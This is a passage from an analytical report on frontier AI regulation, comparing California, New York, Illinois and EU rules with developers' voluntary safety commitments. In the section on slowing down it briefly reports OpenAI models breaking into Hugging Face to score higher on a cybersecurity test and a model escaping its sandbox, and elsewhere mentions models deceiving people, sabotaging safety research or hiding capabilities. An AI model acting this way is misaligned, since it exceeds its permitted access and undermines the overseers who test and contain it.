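SB 53 lacks the feature that made this possible, because only the attorney general can enforce it and developers do not need a permit that an opponent could challenge. The comparison would be much stronger for a law that required approval before release and let outsiders sue over it. Lehane's letter also suggests that the duties themselves were not OpenAI's main objection. The company intended to sign the EU Code, which he said already created requirements similar to many that California was considering. OpenAI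 (2025) complained mainly of a "patchwork of state rules" that could slow innovation without improving safety.

SB 53 could still lead to lawsuits indirectly, because someone suing for negligence could use a developer's published reports as evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, an essay from February 2025, presents this possibility as a benefit. Lawyers commonly warn companies not to put dangers in writing, since an opponent may later show the document to a jury. The essay proposes requiring such documents and letting courts compare them across developers, so that each developer has a reason to keep up with the best. Whether such lawsuits are a drawback therefore depends on how well courts would judge the documents.

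### Competing private regulators

Ball did not trust courts or a government agency to set the standards. He thought judges and juries would write the first rules for AI almost at random, depending on which cases reached them. "One bad ruling", he thought, could set the American industry back by much more than a month. He also thought it unreasonable to hold a developer responsible for whatever its customers do with a general-purpose technology, since victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company.

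He proposed that a government commission license several private bodies, each of which would write its own safety and security standards. A developer could choose one of these bodies and submit to an annual audit. In return, nobody could sue the developer for harm from a customer's misuse of its models. The developer would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. The protection would never cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, for example if a model escaped during internal testing.

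Protection from lawsuits removes one reason for developers to be careful, so the private bodies' requirements have to more than make up for it. In the earlier toy example, a developer's safety effort was 5 if it bore a quarter of the harm and 2 if it bore 4%. If protection from lawsuits caused the same drop, a private body would have to require an effort of more than 5 to improve on the present.

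Developers might also flock to the most lenient body. Ball's remedy is that if the commission finds a private body negligent, it can revoke the licence, and then every developer that chose that body loses its protection. Suppose the protection is worth 50 a year to a developer, a strict body costs it 20 a year and a lenient one costs 5. If the lenient body has a probability p of losing its licence, choosing it costs

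5 + 50p

which is less than 20 whenever p is below 30%. Ball wanted the commission to revoke licences only for serious misconduct, so developers might well put the chance lower than that. His other safeguards, regular audits of the private bodies and limits on how many of their staff come from the industry, would have to do much of the work.

A developer that expects to fail every audit can stay out and risk being sued, so the least careful companies would be in the same position as now. But for companies that join, the proposal is stricter than SB 53, which requires no audits. Ball objects to compulsion and to a single government regulator, but his argument is compatible with high standards.

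### When legislators ask for proof first

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly on the grounds that AI rules should rest on empirical evidence. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that requiring evidence first can block the rules that would produce it.

The essay distinguishes substantive regulation, such as banning a food ingredient, from process regulation, such as requiring nutrition labels. It accepts that poor understanding of a risk can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban. But the same lack of understanding is a reason to require labels now.

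Some invented numbers show why both can be true. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a risk is real. A strict rule would cost 20 and, if the risk is real, prevent harm worth 60. Adopting it now is worth

0.2 × 60 − 20 = −8

so the sceptics are right to oppose it. Now suppose that a reporting duty costs 1 and reveals whether the risk is real in time to act. The government then adopts the strict rule only when it is worthwhile, and the reporting duty is worth

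0.2 × (60 − 20) − 1 = 7

A government that requires proof before adopting either rule will adopt neither, and may never learn which case it is in. This result depends on the reports being informative. If they have less than a one in eight chance of revealing the truth, the burden of the reporting duty outweighs its benefit. The Reason Foundation saw this danger in routine filings.

Companies control much of the evidence about AI's risks, so it may not become public unless the law requires them to report it. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on what had gone wrong. A good safety record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it. Engineers discounted the warnings partly because of those successes.

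The essay lists 15 measures that governments could take without first agreeing on which risks are serious. Several go beyond SB 53, including registration of frontier models, risk assessments by independent third parties, and reports on how much computing power a developer uses and where. The essay answers the complaint that these are too burdensome by saying that leading developers had already publicly committed to the most demanding of them, such as risk assessments. It adds that if the reports later lead to stricter rules, that will be because the information persuaded people.

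Some sceptics of regulation support certain requirements. Guha and colleagues recommended reports of harmful incidents and government oversight of outside audits. Koonin would require developers to keep detailed records of their tests and incidents and let officials inspect them in confidence. He also saw merit in letting those officials require safeguards before a problem becomes a crisis, a power that SB 53 does not give California.

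### Which rules the arguments count against

Two of the five arguments count mainly against detailed technical rules, and the other three can count against any demanding rule.

| Argument | Detailed rule, such as a fixed test | Broad duty, such as keeping risk acceptably low |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows what works | Strong | Weak, unless no known method would satisfy the duty |
| The rule may freeze a poor method | Strong | Does not apply |
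| Agencies lack expert staff | Moderate, since officials can at least check whether the test took place | Strong |
| Delay is costly | Depends on how long a release must wait | The same |
| Courts may expand the duty | Moderate | Strong if outsiders can sue |

No single form of rule avoids all of these problems. A law can avoid freezing methods in place by imposing a broad duty, so that danger doesn't justify opposing every strict rule. But a broad duty still requires staff who can judge compliance, and it gives courts more room to interpret the law.

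Requiring developers to let an outside auditor check whether they followed their own frameworks avoids many of these difficulties. Such a law prescribes no test, need not delay a release, and can rule out private lawsuits. The regulator would have to judge the auditors instead of the models, which is easier but not trivial, because a developer that chooses and pays its auditor has some influence over what the auditor reports.

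## Whether developers keep up voluntary practice without a law

A law that copies voluntary practice adds much more if that practice would otherwise weaken, so disagreements about AI regulation often start with what developers would do without one. The record goes back only to 2023, but companies have kept some promises, rewritten others, and taken a few costly steps that nobody required.

### How many promises companies kept

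Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on the eight White House commitments. These were the 15 that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. The commitments do not specify what counts as keeping them, so the researchers broke them into 30 yes-or-no questions. On the security of model weights, for instance, they asked whether a company had cybersecurity practices for its weights, ran a programme to detect insider threats, and gave access only to staff who needed it.

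Two researchers separately scored every company on every question, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but the company scores it describes fit the lower figure.)

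Companies scored highest, averaging 92%, on watermarking AI-generated images and sound or otherwise showing where they came from, but many passed only because they make no models that produce either. The eight that do make such models averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which is similar to advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the US government, and companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

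The scores measure published evidence, not safety. Seven of the eight commitments did not require companies to publish anything, so a company with excellent but secret security would score zero. Some of the companies barely develop models and have few weights to protect. Other scores were generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

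The study also measured practice at only one point in time, so it cannot show whether practice was getting better or worse, or whether the companies did anything they would not have done without the commitments. It does show a wide gap between the first seven signatories, which averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023, which averaged 45%. A law that made every company match the leaders would therefore have required real changes from many of them, even if the leaders kept up their practice voluntarily.

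### Grades over time

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more useful for tracking trends because the institute repeats it. Its reviewers grade developers on 37 indicators covering risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, plans for existential safety, governance and information sharing.

| Developer | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety framework, summer 2026 |
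|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

Of the eight developers with two grades, four got a lower grade the second time, one got a higher grade and three got the same grade. This is weak evidence of decline, since most of the changes are small, a grade can fall because reviewers have come to expect more, and the institute campaigns for stricter regulation.

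According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index's reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. The same edition of the index reported that several of these companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. These findings are compatible, because a company can describe its safety work in more detail while weakening its commitment to pause.

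### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest case of a company withdrawing a promise. Semafor describes the old policy as requiring Anthropic to stop training a model that reached a given threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that Anthropic now considers some commitments sensible only if other companies match them. The company turned these into recommendations for the whole industry. One is RAND Security Level 4, a standard for protecting model weights against most attacks by the best state hackers. After the revision, Anthropic no longer promised to reach this standard by itself. People who want stricter regulation had already named theft by states as a gap in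 voluntary practice.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. According to the policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

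A commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) LessWrong post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, gave a numerical example of this reasoning. Suppose a company thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if the company builds it quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would lower the chance by 20 percentage points. If a law slowed everyone down and raised the chance to 90%, the same company would want the law. But each rival can make the same calculation, assuming that it is the careful one, and then nobody stops.

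The revision also introduced regular risk reports that go beyond system cards, and a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals. The policy includes procedures for outside reviewers to examine the risk reports. According to GovAI, Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, and it promised to match a competitor's safeguards if they were more effective and cost about the same. By July 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4, with the same main sections.

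Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and offered more information in return. A law requiring developers to publish frameworks and reports would not have prevented this, because it would have covered only the disclosures that Anthropic was expanding anyway. The case for codification therefore depends on which practices the law covers. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the change, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely still believed it had broken its commitments, and that some now do not trust any developer's promises.

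OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions give OpenAI less freedom than a general right to match competitors would, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

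Clauses like this make the baseline depend on the least careful company. In the earlier example, developers A, B and C made safety efforts of 8, 6 and 2. If no developer will stay more than 4 points above the weakest, A will eventually drop to 6. A rule requiring 6 would raise C by 4 points and let A stay at 8, so total effort would be 6 points higher than without the rule, even though A already meets it. Comparing the rule only with A's current practice would miss this effect. However, the rule has to apply to C, which may be difficult if C is in another country.

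### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A company can also leave its written promise unchanged but interpret it narrowly when applying it. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes this as the first release the company treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity, although it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold.

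OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with high cyber risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing the model, and accused it of violating SB 53. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, and that the safeguards were necessary only if the cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work alone for long periods. The company conceded that its wording was ambiguous, and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report released with the model.

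An outsider can't tell from the wording alone whether OpenAI meant the narrower requirement all along. Either way, a clarification released with the product does little to constrain a company, because the company can choose the reading that fits the product. OpenAI does deserve some credit for treating the model as high-risk without firm proof, since it could have insisted on more evidence.

If the framework were purely voluntary, the dispute would end with each side's public statement. Because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, California's attorney general could investigate which reading is right. Putting voluntary practice into law would therefore be useful even if that practice had not weakened. It would be more useful if regulators also required companies to write their promises clearly enough to test.

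### Slowing down without a law

Several developers slowed down in the summer and autumn of 2026, which a simple account of competition would not predict. In July, OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

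A pause after an accident is weaker evidence than a pause before one, because the company may have had to fix its systems anyway. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of an AI standards non-profit, told Fortune in September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and said serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

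Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model is the best evidence that a developer will voluntarily accept a competitive disadvantage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. He said the company would use the delay of at least six weeks mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

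On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), AI companies would agree on the limits, and safeguards would have to be in place before each increase in capability. The proposal requires little of OpenAI until others accept it. It would be much more significant if OpenAI named a limit and stopped at it.

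Amodei also calls his theory of why voluntary practice might spread the "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

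This mechanism may well explain why safety frameworks spread so quickly after 2023, since skilled researchers are scarce and publishing a framework is an easy way to attract them. But Amodei is not a neutral source, and he gives no figures. The mechanism also did not preserve the more demanding promise to pause, which Anthropic itself gave up because its competitors were not bound by a similar promise. It probably works best for practices that recruits notice and competitors can adopt without giving up much.

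### How much the delay changes

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models the speed of AI progress, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). They thought their model slightly underestimated the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

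Anthropic will also try a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants legislation to set this period at perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that the effects are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

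| Step | Lifland's estimate of the delay | Gould and Bostock's estimate of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one training run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | None given |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research | 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait, or 60–90 days for Lifland | About 2 months to full automation of AI research | 126 days to superintelligence |

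Both sets of estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. Their results for waiting periods also assume that developers keep up the practice throughout a period of very fast progress.

Some critics found the voluntary steps close to worthless. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plans to slowing from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After reading the details, he thought 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and was presenting a normal gap as a pause. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick.

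The estimates of delay leave out part of the benefit. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, that may be worth more than three days of extra time. Nobody outside the company can yet tell whether it will do so.

Anthropic volunteered a 14-day waiting period and asked for a law requiring one at least four times as long. The gap between the two is an unusually direct measure of the difference between what a careful developer will do alone and what it thinks all developers should do. In *Pacing the Frontier (2026)*, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic and its rivals, described the same problem. They stated that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

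### Does a law discourage volunteering?

Even if voluntary practice is fragile, a law might weaken it further through the ratchet effect. Critics of SB 53 expect companies to write thinner frameworks once they can be penalized for breaking them.

Anthropic is one example of how a company might respond to a law. Before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate document. When it announced version 3.0 of the scaling policy, Anthropic (2026) called the policy a "voluntary framework".

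A company has good reason to keep two documents, because it can describe what the law requires in one and try more ambitious ideas in the other without risking a penalty whenever one fails. If every ambitious goal became enforceable, lawyers would probably remove many of them. But the arrangement also lets a company keep its boldest promises out of the document that the law requires it to follow. The promise to pause that Anthropic dropped was in its voluntary document. SB 53 still covers the voluntary document in part, because it bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risks, wherever the developer makes them.

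Anthropic dropped the promise two months after SB 53 took effect and gave competition as the reason. The timing alone does not show that the law was to blame, because a company trying to avoid legal duties would have had little need to weaken a document it already treated as voluntary.

Developers have also continued to take voluntary steps since the law took effect. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as an employee. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six companies signed the White House accord of September 2026. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was already considering whether to give the accord legal force.

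Companies that greatly feared their promises would become legal duties had reason not to sign the accord. Those that signed may have done so because it would bind their rivals too, because they expected a law anyway and wanted to shape it, or because they hoped to avoid something stricter. The accord is therefore evidence against the simplest version of the ratchet effect, in which the prospect of a law stops companies from volunteering. But companies might still volunteer more if they expected no law.

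### What happened in the chemical industry

The AI record is too short to show what happens to voluntary programmes over a decade. Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's programme, has a longer record and better data. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether it had made its members pollute less.

The industry's main trade association required its members to adopt the programme, which included more than 100 management practices. Members set their own targets and reported their own progress, and no outsider had to check the reports. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled a company for falling short.

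King and Lenox collected federal data on toxic releases from 3,606 chemical plants, covering 1987 to 1996 and so including years before the programme began. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, then compared the prediction with its actual emissions. For example, a plant that emitted 120 units when similar plants emitted 100 was 20 units worse than expected. If the excess fell to 10 the next year, the plant had improved relative to its peers, regardless of how the industry as a whole had changed.

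Companies in the programme polluted more than similar companies outside it, and they improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, but few companies joined or left during those years, which limited what this method could detect. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about concluding that the programme had made its members worse, though they found no sign that it had made them better.

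Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade. Companies outside the programme began to improve faster after 1990, while members kept improving at about the same pace as before. King and Lenox suggested that the programme may have turned public attention towards the non-members. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were at the start.

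Their main explanation was opportunism. A company with a poor record can join a voluntary programme to improve its image, then adopt the required procedures on paper and do little else. The programme makes careful and careless companies look alike, so the careless ones escape pressure they would otherwise face.

AI safety frameworks share some of Responsible Care's weaknesses, since developers set their own thresholds and mostly assess their own progress. But Responsible Care had well over 100 member companies, most of them obscure, while there are few frontier developers and journalists watch them closely. Also, unlike Responsible Care's members, the six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's safety association, did better than nonmembers. Wang and colleagues found that they averaged 74% on the White House commitments, against 41% for the other ten companies.

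That contrast is less reassuring than it looks, because Wang and colleagues scored what companies had published. Members of Responsible Care might also have scored well in a study of their policies and procedures. King and Lenox could judge members by their emissions because the law required plants to report them, but nobody has a comparable measure of how dangerous a developer's models are.

Self-regulation appears to have worked better in nuclear power. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who judged that an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute dealt with fewer companies, and regulation limited the competition between them. It could also count on the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission to punish a company that ignored it. From the two cases, King and Lenox suggest that voluntary programmes may need well-informed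 outsiders who can impose penalties.

The chemical industry later moved in that direction. Responding to the research, an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle (2002) that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new mandatory security programme included third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King described more recent research that seemed to show the changes had helped. Companies in the programme had become more likely to have environmental management systems that reduced the toxic chemicals they generated. The industry had changed several things at once, so the improvement cannot be credited to outside checks alone.

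## How much the enacted AI laws add to what developers did

Frontier developers used to choose what to report about their safety work, but California, New York, Illinois and the EU now require them to report on it. The three state laws mostly require developers to publish safety policies and follow them. The EU's rules also cover how developers assess risk, although developers still decide how much risk is acceptable.

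### What the four laws require

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Under the text in AGORA's archive, a large developer's framework must cover ten topics, including risk thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using its models internally. The legislature said it intended to create more transparency, and that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care".

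New York's RAISE Act changed substantially after legislators passed it in June 2025. According to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025), the June version barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer could have broken this rule while fully following its own framework. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* gives the maximum penalties as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

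Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, which she signed in March 2026. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops the ban on releasing dangerous models and cuts the maximum penalties by 90%.

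Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says that New York and California require identical frameworks. The frameworks must cover the same ten topics, but California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" them, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules under the act, so it could insist on that detail.

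New York also bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement naming its main owners and paid its share of the office's costs. This rule has no equivalent in voluntary practice. The payments partly address the complaint that no agency could afford to check compliance.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law built on the same template. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit of whether the developer complies (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

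The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice details these broad duties. The EU deadlines and outside checks in the table come from the Code.

| | California | New York, as amended | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
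| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 | August 2025 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside checks | Disclose any use of them | Disclose any use of them | Yearly audit of compliance | Outside tests of models, with exceptions |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes | Mainly through a separate EU directive |
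| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### Which companies the laws cover

A law can improve the practices of lagging developers only if it covers them. New York and Illinois copied SB 53's thresholds of 10²⁶ computing operations for a model and $500 million in annual revenue for a large developer. Outsiders have to estimate how much computing power went into a model, and their estimates differ. Brookings wrote that no existing model had reached the computing threshold, though it expected the law to cover five to eight companies.

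CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine sets of rules and proposals, cites May 2026 estimates that three models, all from xAI and OpenAI, were above the states' threshold of 10²⁶ operations. About 15 more were between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, where the EU's rules apply but the states' do not. These counts may be too low, because Anthropic published a framework to comply with SB 53 even though none of the three models was its own.

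The California and New York laws require frontier developers with revenue below $500 million to publish basic facts about each new model, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the civil penalties for breaking these rules apply only to larger developers.

### Provision by provision

The next table compares the laws with what developers had already published. "Already done by the leaders" means that the leading companies did roughly what the law requires, so for them the law mainly adds enforcement. "New only to laggards" means that the leaders did it but many other developers clearly fell short. "New to all" means that no developer is known to have done it in the required form, so a practice that a company kept private could appear as new.

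| Provision | State laws | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Already done by the leaders | Already done by the leaders |
| System card or similar report | New only to laggards | New only to laggards |
| Incident reports to government | New to all | New to all |
| Regular reports on internal use | New to all | Not required for models that stay internal |
| Whistleblower protection | New to all, but absent in New York | Adds little to existing EU law |
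| Outside evaluation | Already done by the leaders; Illinois's audit is new to all | New only to laggards |
| Risk estimation | Not required | New to all |
| Preset risk tiers | Already done by the leaders | New only to laggards |
| Security goal | Not required, only a description of security practices | New only to laggards |
| Penalties | New to all | New to all |

New York's legislature repeated California's finding that the major developers already published frameworks. But those frameworks were often weak. CSIS cites a Midas Project tracker that graded companies on the Seoul commitments, giving Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse. The state laws specify which topics a framework must cover but do little about its quality. They do turn one Seoul promise into a legal duty by requiring a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and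 its reasons within 30 days.

Companies published system cards inconsistently, and many cards left out safety evaluations entirely, according to *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), an AI Frontiers commentary by Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the Code. SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk for each new model, which it can do in a system card. Under the Code, developers send a similar report to the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and include at least five random samples of the model's answers from each relevant test, so that officials can form their own view.

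The duty to report incidents to a government by a deadline is new for every developer, although OpenAI and Anthropic already shared some non-public information with the US government. The states define a critical safety incident narrowly. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, or if the thief uses the model to cause a catastrophe. If spies copied the weights of the world's most capable model but caused no such harm, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft.

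Under the Code, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the developer would have five days to report the same theft. It would also have to investigate the causes, send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submit a final report within 60 days of that. The report must analyse the root cause, including which safeguards failed. State laws lack such a requirement, as LaRoche complained.

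The states go further than the EU on internal use. New York and Illinois adopted the requirement in California's SB 53 for quarterly summaries of internal-use risks. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, while New York requires its office to agree to the change. Papadatos points out that the AI Act covers only models on the EU market, so the Code would not apply to a model built purely for the developer's own research.

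The whistleblower rules in California's SB 53 give employees rights that no company policy could create. Tran recalls that OpenAI faced a backlash in May 2024 for pressing departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company. SB 53 bans contracts that stop safety staff from reporting catastrophic dangers or violations. If a dismissed employee shows that such a report contributed to the dismissal, the developer must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

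These whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who notices a skipped test has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York dropped whistleblower protections from the final version of its law, which CSIS called a missed opportunity because such protections are inexpensive and effective.

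### Two kinds of outside check

California and New York require developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but a developer can comply by saying it used none. Illinois and the EU do require outside checks, though of different kinds.

The Illinois audit examines whether a developer complies with the law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an engrossed version of the bill from before final passage, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, assesses the developer's internal controls, and lists any material departures from the law. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. The audits start in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate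 Frontier AI* (2026).

These rules reduce the auditor's temptation to please the client, although the developer still chooses whom to hire. A bigger limitation is that the auditor only checks whether the developer followed its own framework. If the framework promises one short test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, and the developer runs it, the auditor should report that the developer complied, even if every specialist thinks the test is too easy.

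The Code requires outsiders to test the model itself. They must have suitable expertise, enough computing power, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. A developer can skip outside testing if the model is similar to one already judged safe, or if the developer searched early and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Some leading developers already let outsiders test their models, but without the Code a company could give them less time and access.

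The Code also requires developers to give a suitable number of independent researchers free access to a model after its release. If the researchers follow certain rules, the developer may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings. The developer normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

### Risk estimates, tiers and security

The Code differs most from earlier practice in how it requires developers to assess risk. Papadatos reported in July 2025 that developers typically only compared test results with a capability threshold. For example, a developer might find that its model could not yet guide an amateur through making a pathogen, and conclude that the safeguards for that ability were unnecessary. The Code also requires developers to work out, step by step, how a disaster could happen, and to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.

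The Code accepts a rating such as "moderate", or a grid that combines "unlikely" with "high impact", in place of a numerical estimate. Campos wanted numerical limits on risk, as in the nuclear industry, and the Code requires much less. Still, a developer that rates a risk "unlikely" must give reasons that an official can question.

Developers must also define measurable risk tiers in advance, including at least one that the model has not reached, and estimate when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far. Leading developers' frameworks already contained capability thresholds, but the Code also requires developers to explain why staying within their tiers keeps the risk acceptable, leave a safety margin for errors in testing, and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. Setting the tiers in advance should make it harder for a developer to relax them because a new model has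 failed.

Under the Code, the developer sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include at least dishonest insiders and a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. The developer must also consider other attackers it expects, but the Code doesn't expressly require protection against states, whose intelligence services could spend far more. It therefore only partly fills the gap that Bengio and colleagues identified. Even so, most of the companies that Wang and colleagues scored got no points for protecting model weights, so the minimum may be a real change for them.

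### Had companies already promised what the Code requires?

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the Code's third draft with documents published by more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The researchers searched safety frameworks, model cards and other public documents for passages relevant to each measure in the draft's 16 safety commitments. For most of the measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

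CSIS describes this result as "a great deal of alignment" between the Code and industry practice, while CSET judges that the chapter goes "far beyond" current practice. Both can be right, because Stelling and colleagues looked for precedents, while CSET compared the Code with the whole field.

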